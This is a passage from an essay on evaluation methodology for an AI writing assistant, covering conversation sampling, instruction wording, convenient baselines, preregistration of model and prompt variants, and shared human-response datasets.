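With users' permission, the developer could take 300 random conversations from the app and group them by what the writer wanted. If a type of request never appears among the 300, it probably makes up less than about 1% of use. The developer can test the common types and any rare ones where a mistake would do serious harm. The general verdict covers the types tested. Past conversations are an imperfect guide, though, because people who wanted blunt criticism may already have left for another app.

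Many changes in wording don't require new human participants. "Help the writer get the draft right" and "Help make this draft accurate" set the same task for a person, but a model may respond to them differently. If the pilot shows that people treat the wordings alike, the developer can test the assistant on five wordings of each instruction and still use only two groups of people. Lin likewise recommends crossing content with superficial features, such as labels and answer order, so that researchers can separate their effects.

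### Choosing the convenient baseline

Assistant A's developer could truthfully advertise that the assistant corrects mistakes more often than people do, and a competitor could truthfully claim that it does so less often, if each left out a different group of people from the comparison.

Researchers have more choices to make when the model's settings can vary too. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number to pull a later estimate toward it. The versions differed in several ways, including the model, the system prompt and the handling of extreme answers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have found three models that agreed on almost any conclusion. Even the small diary study would have 60 possible comparisons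 with two instructions for people, two for the assistant, five wordings and three ways to score a vague correction.

Vaccaro proposes preregistration, which means publicly recording the plan before collecting data. Researchers would list every model and prompt variant they intend to test, say how they will combine the results, and then report every result. For the diary study, the plan would also name the human groups, the margin and the result that would count as a flip. It should list any framings that must not change the verdict, such as permission to ignore dangerous errors.

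Vaccaro argues that preregistration makes sense even for experiments that anyone can rerun for a dollar, because the low cost makes it easier to search for a favorable version, and publishing the final code doesn't reveal the versions a researcher abandoned. The case for preregistration is stronger for human baselines, because few readers will recruit 800 people to check the result.

A more serious problem is that a developer can run exploratory tests before preregistering. Vaccaro's template includes a disclosure of pilot tests, but a dishonest researcher could lie. A developer could also openly preregister only the framing that supports its claim. The conclusion would then be misleading even though the plan was honest, so the framings should come from a sample of real use, preferably drawn by someone outside the company.

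If several developers shared a dataset, with the same drafts and the same human replies under every instruction, each would pay less, and it would be easy to spot when one left out an unfavorable group. Kang and colleagues plan to release their human responses along with the experiment, and Kulveit and colleagues call for shared testing platforms and records of people working with AI.

Shared data go out of date. Models may train on the drafts, so some should stay private, and people's habits may change as they get used to AI feedback. Details can also get lost when others reuse the data, as happened with the memory test behind the "free-viewing" eye-tracking dataset. The full instructions should therefore be in the same file as the replies, so that anyone who downloads the 30% figure also sees that those people had been told to be supportive.
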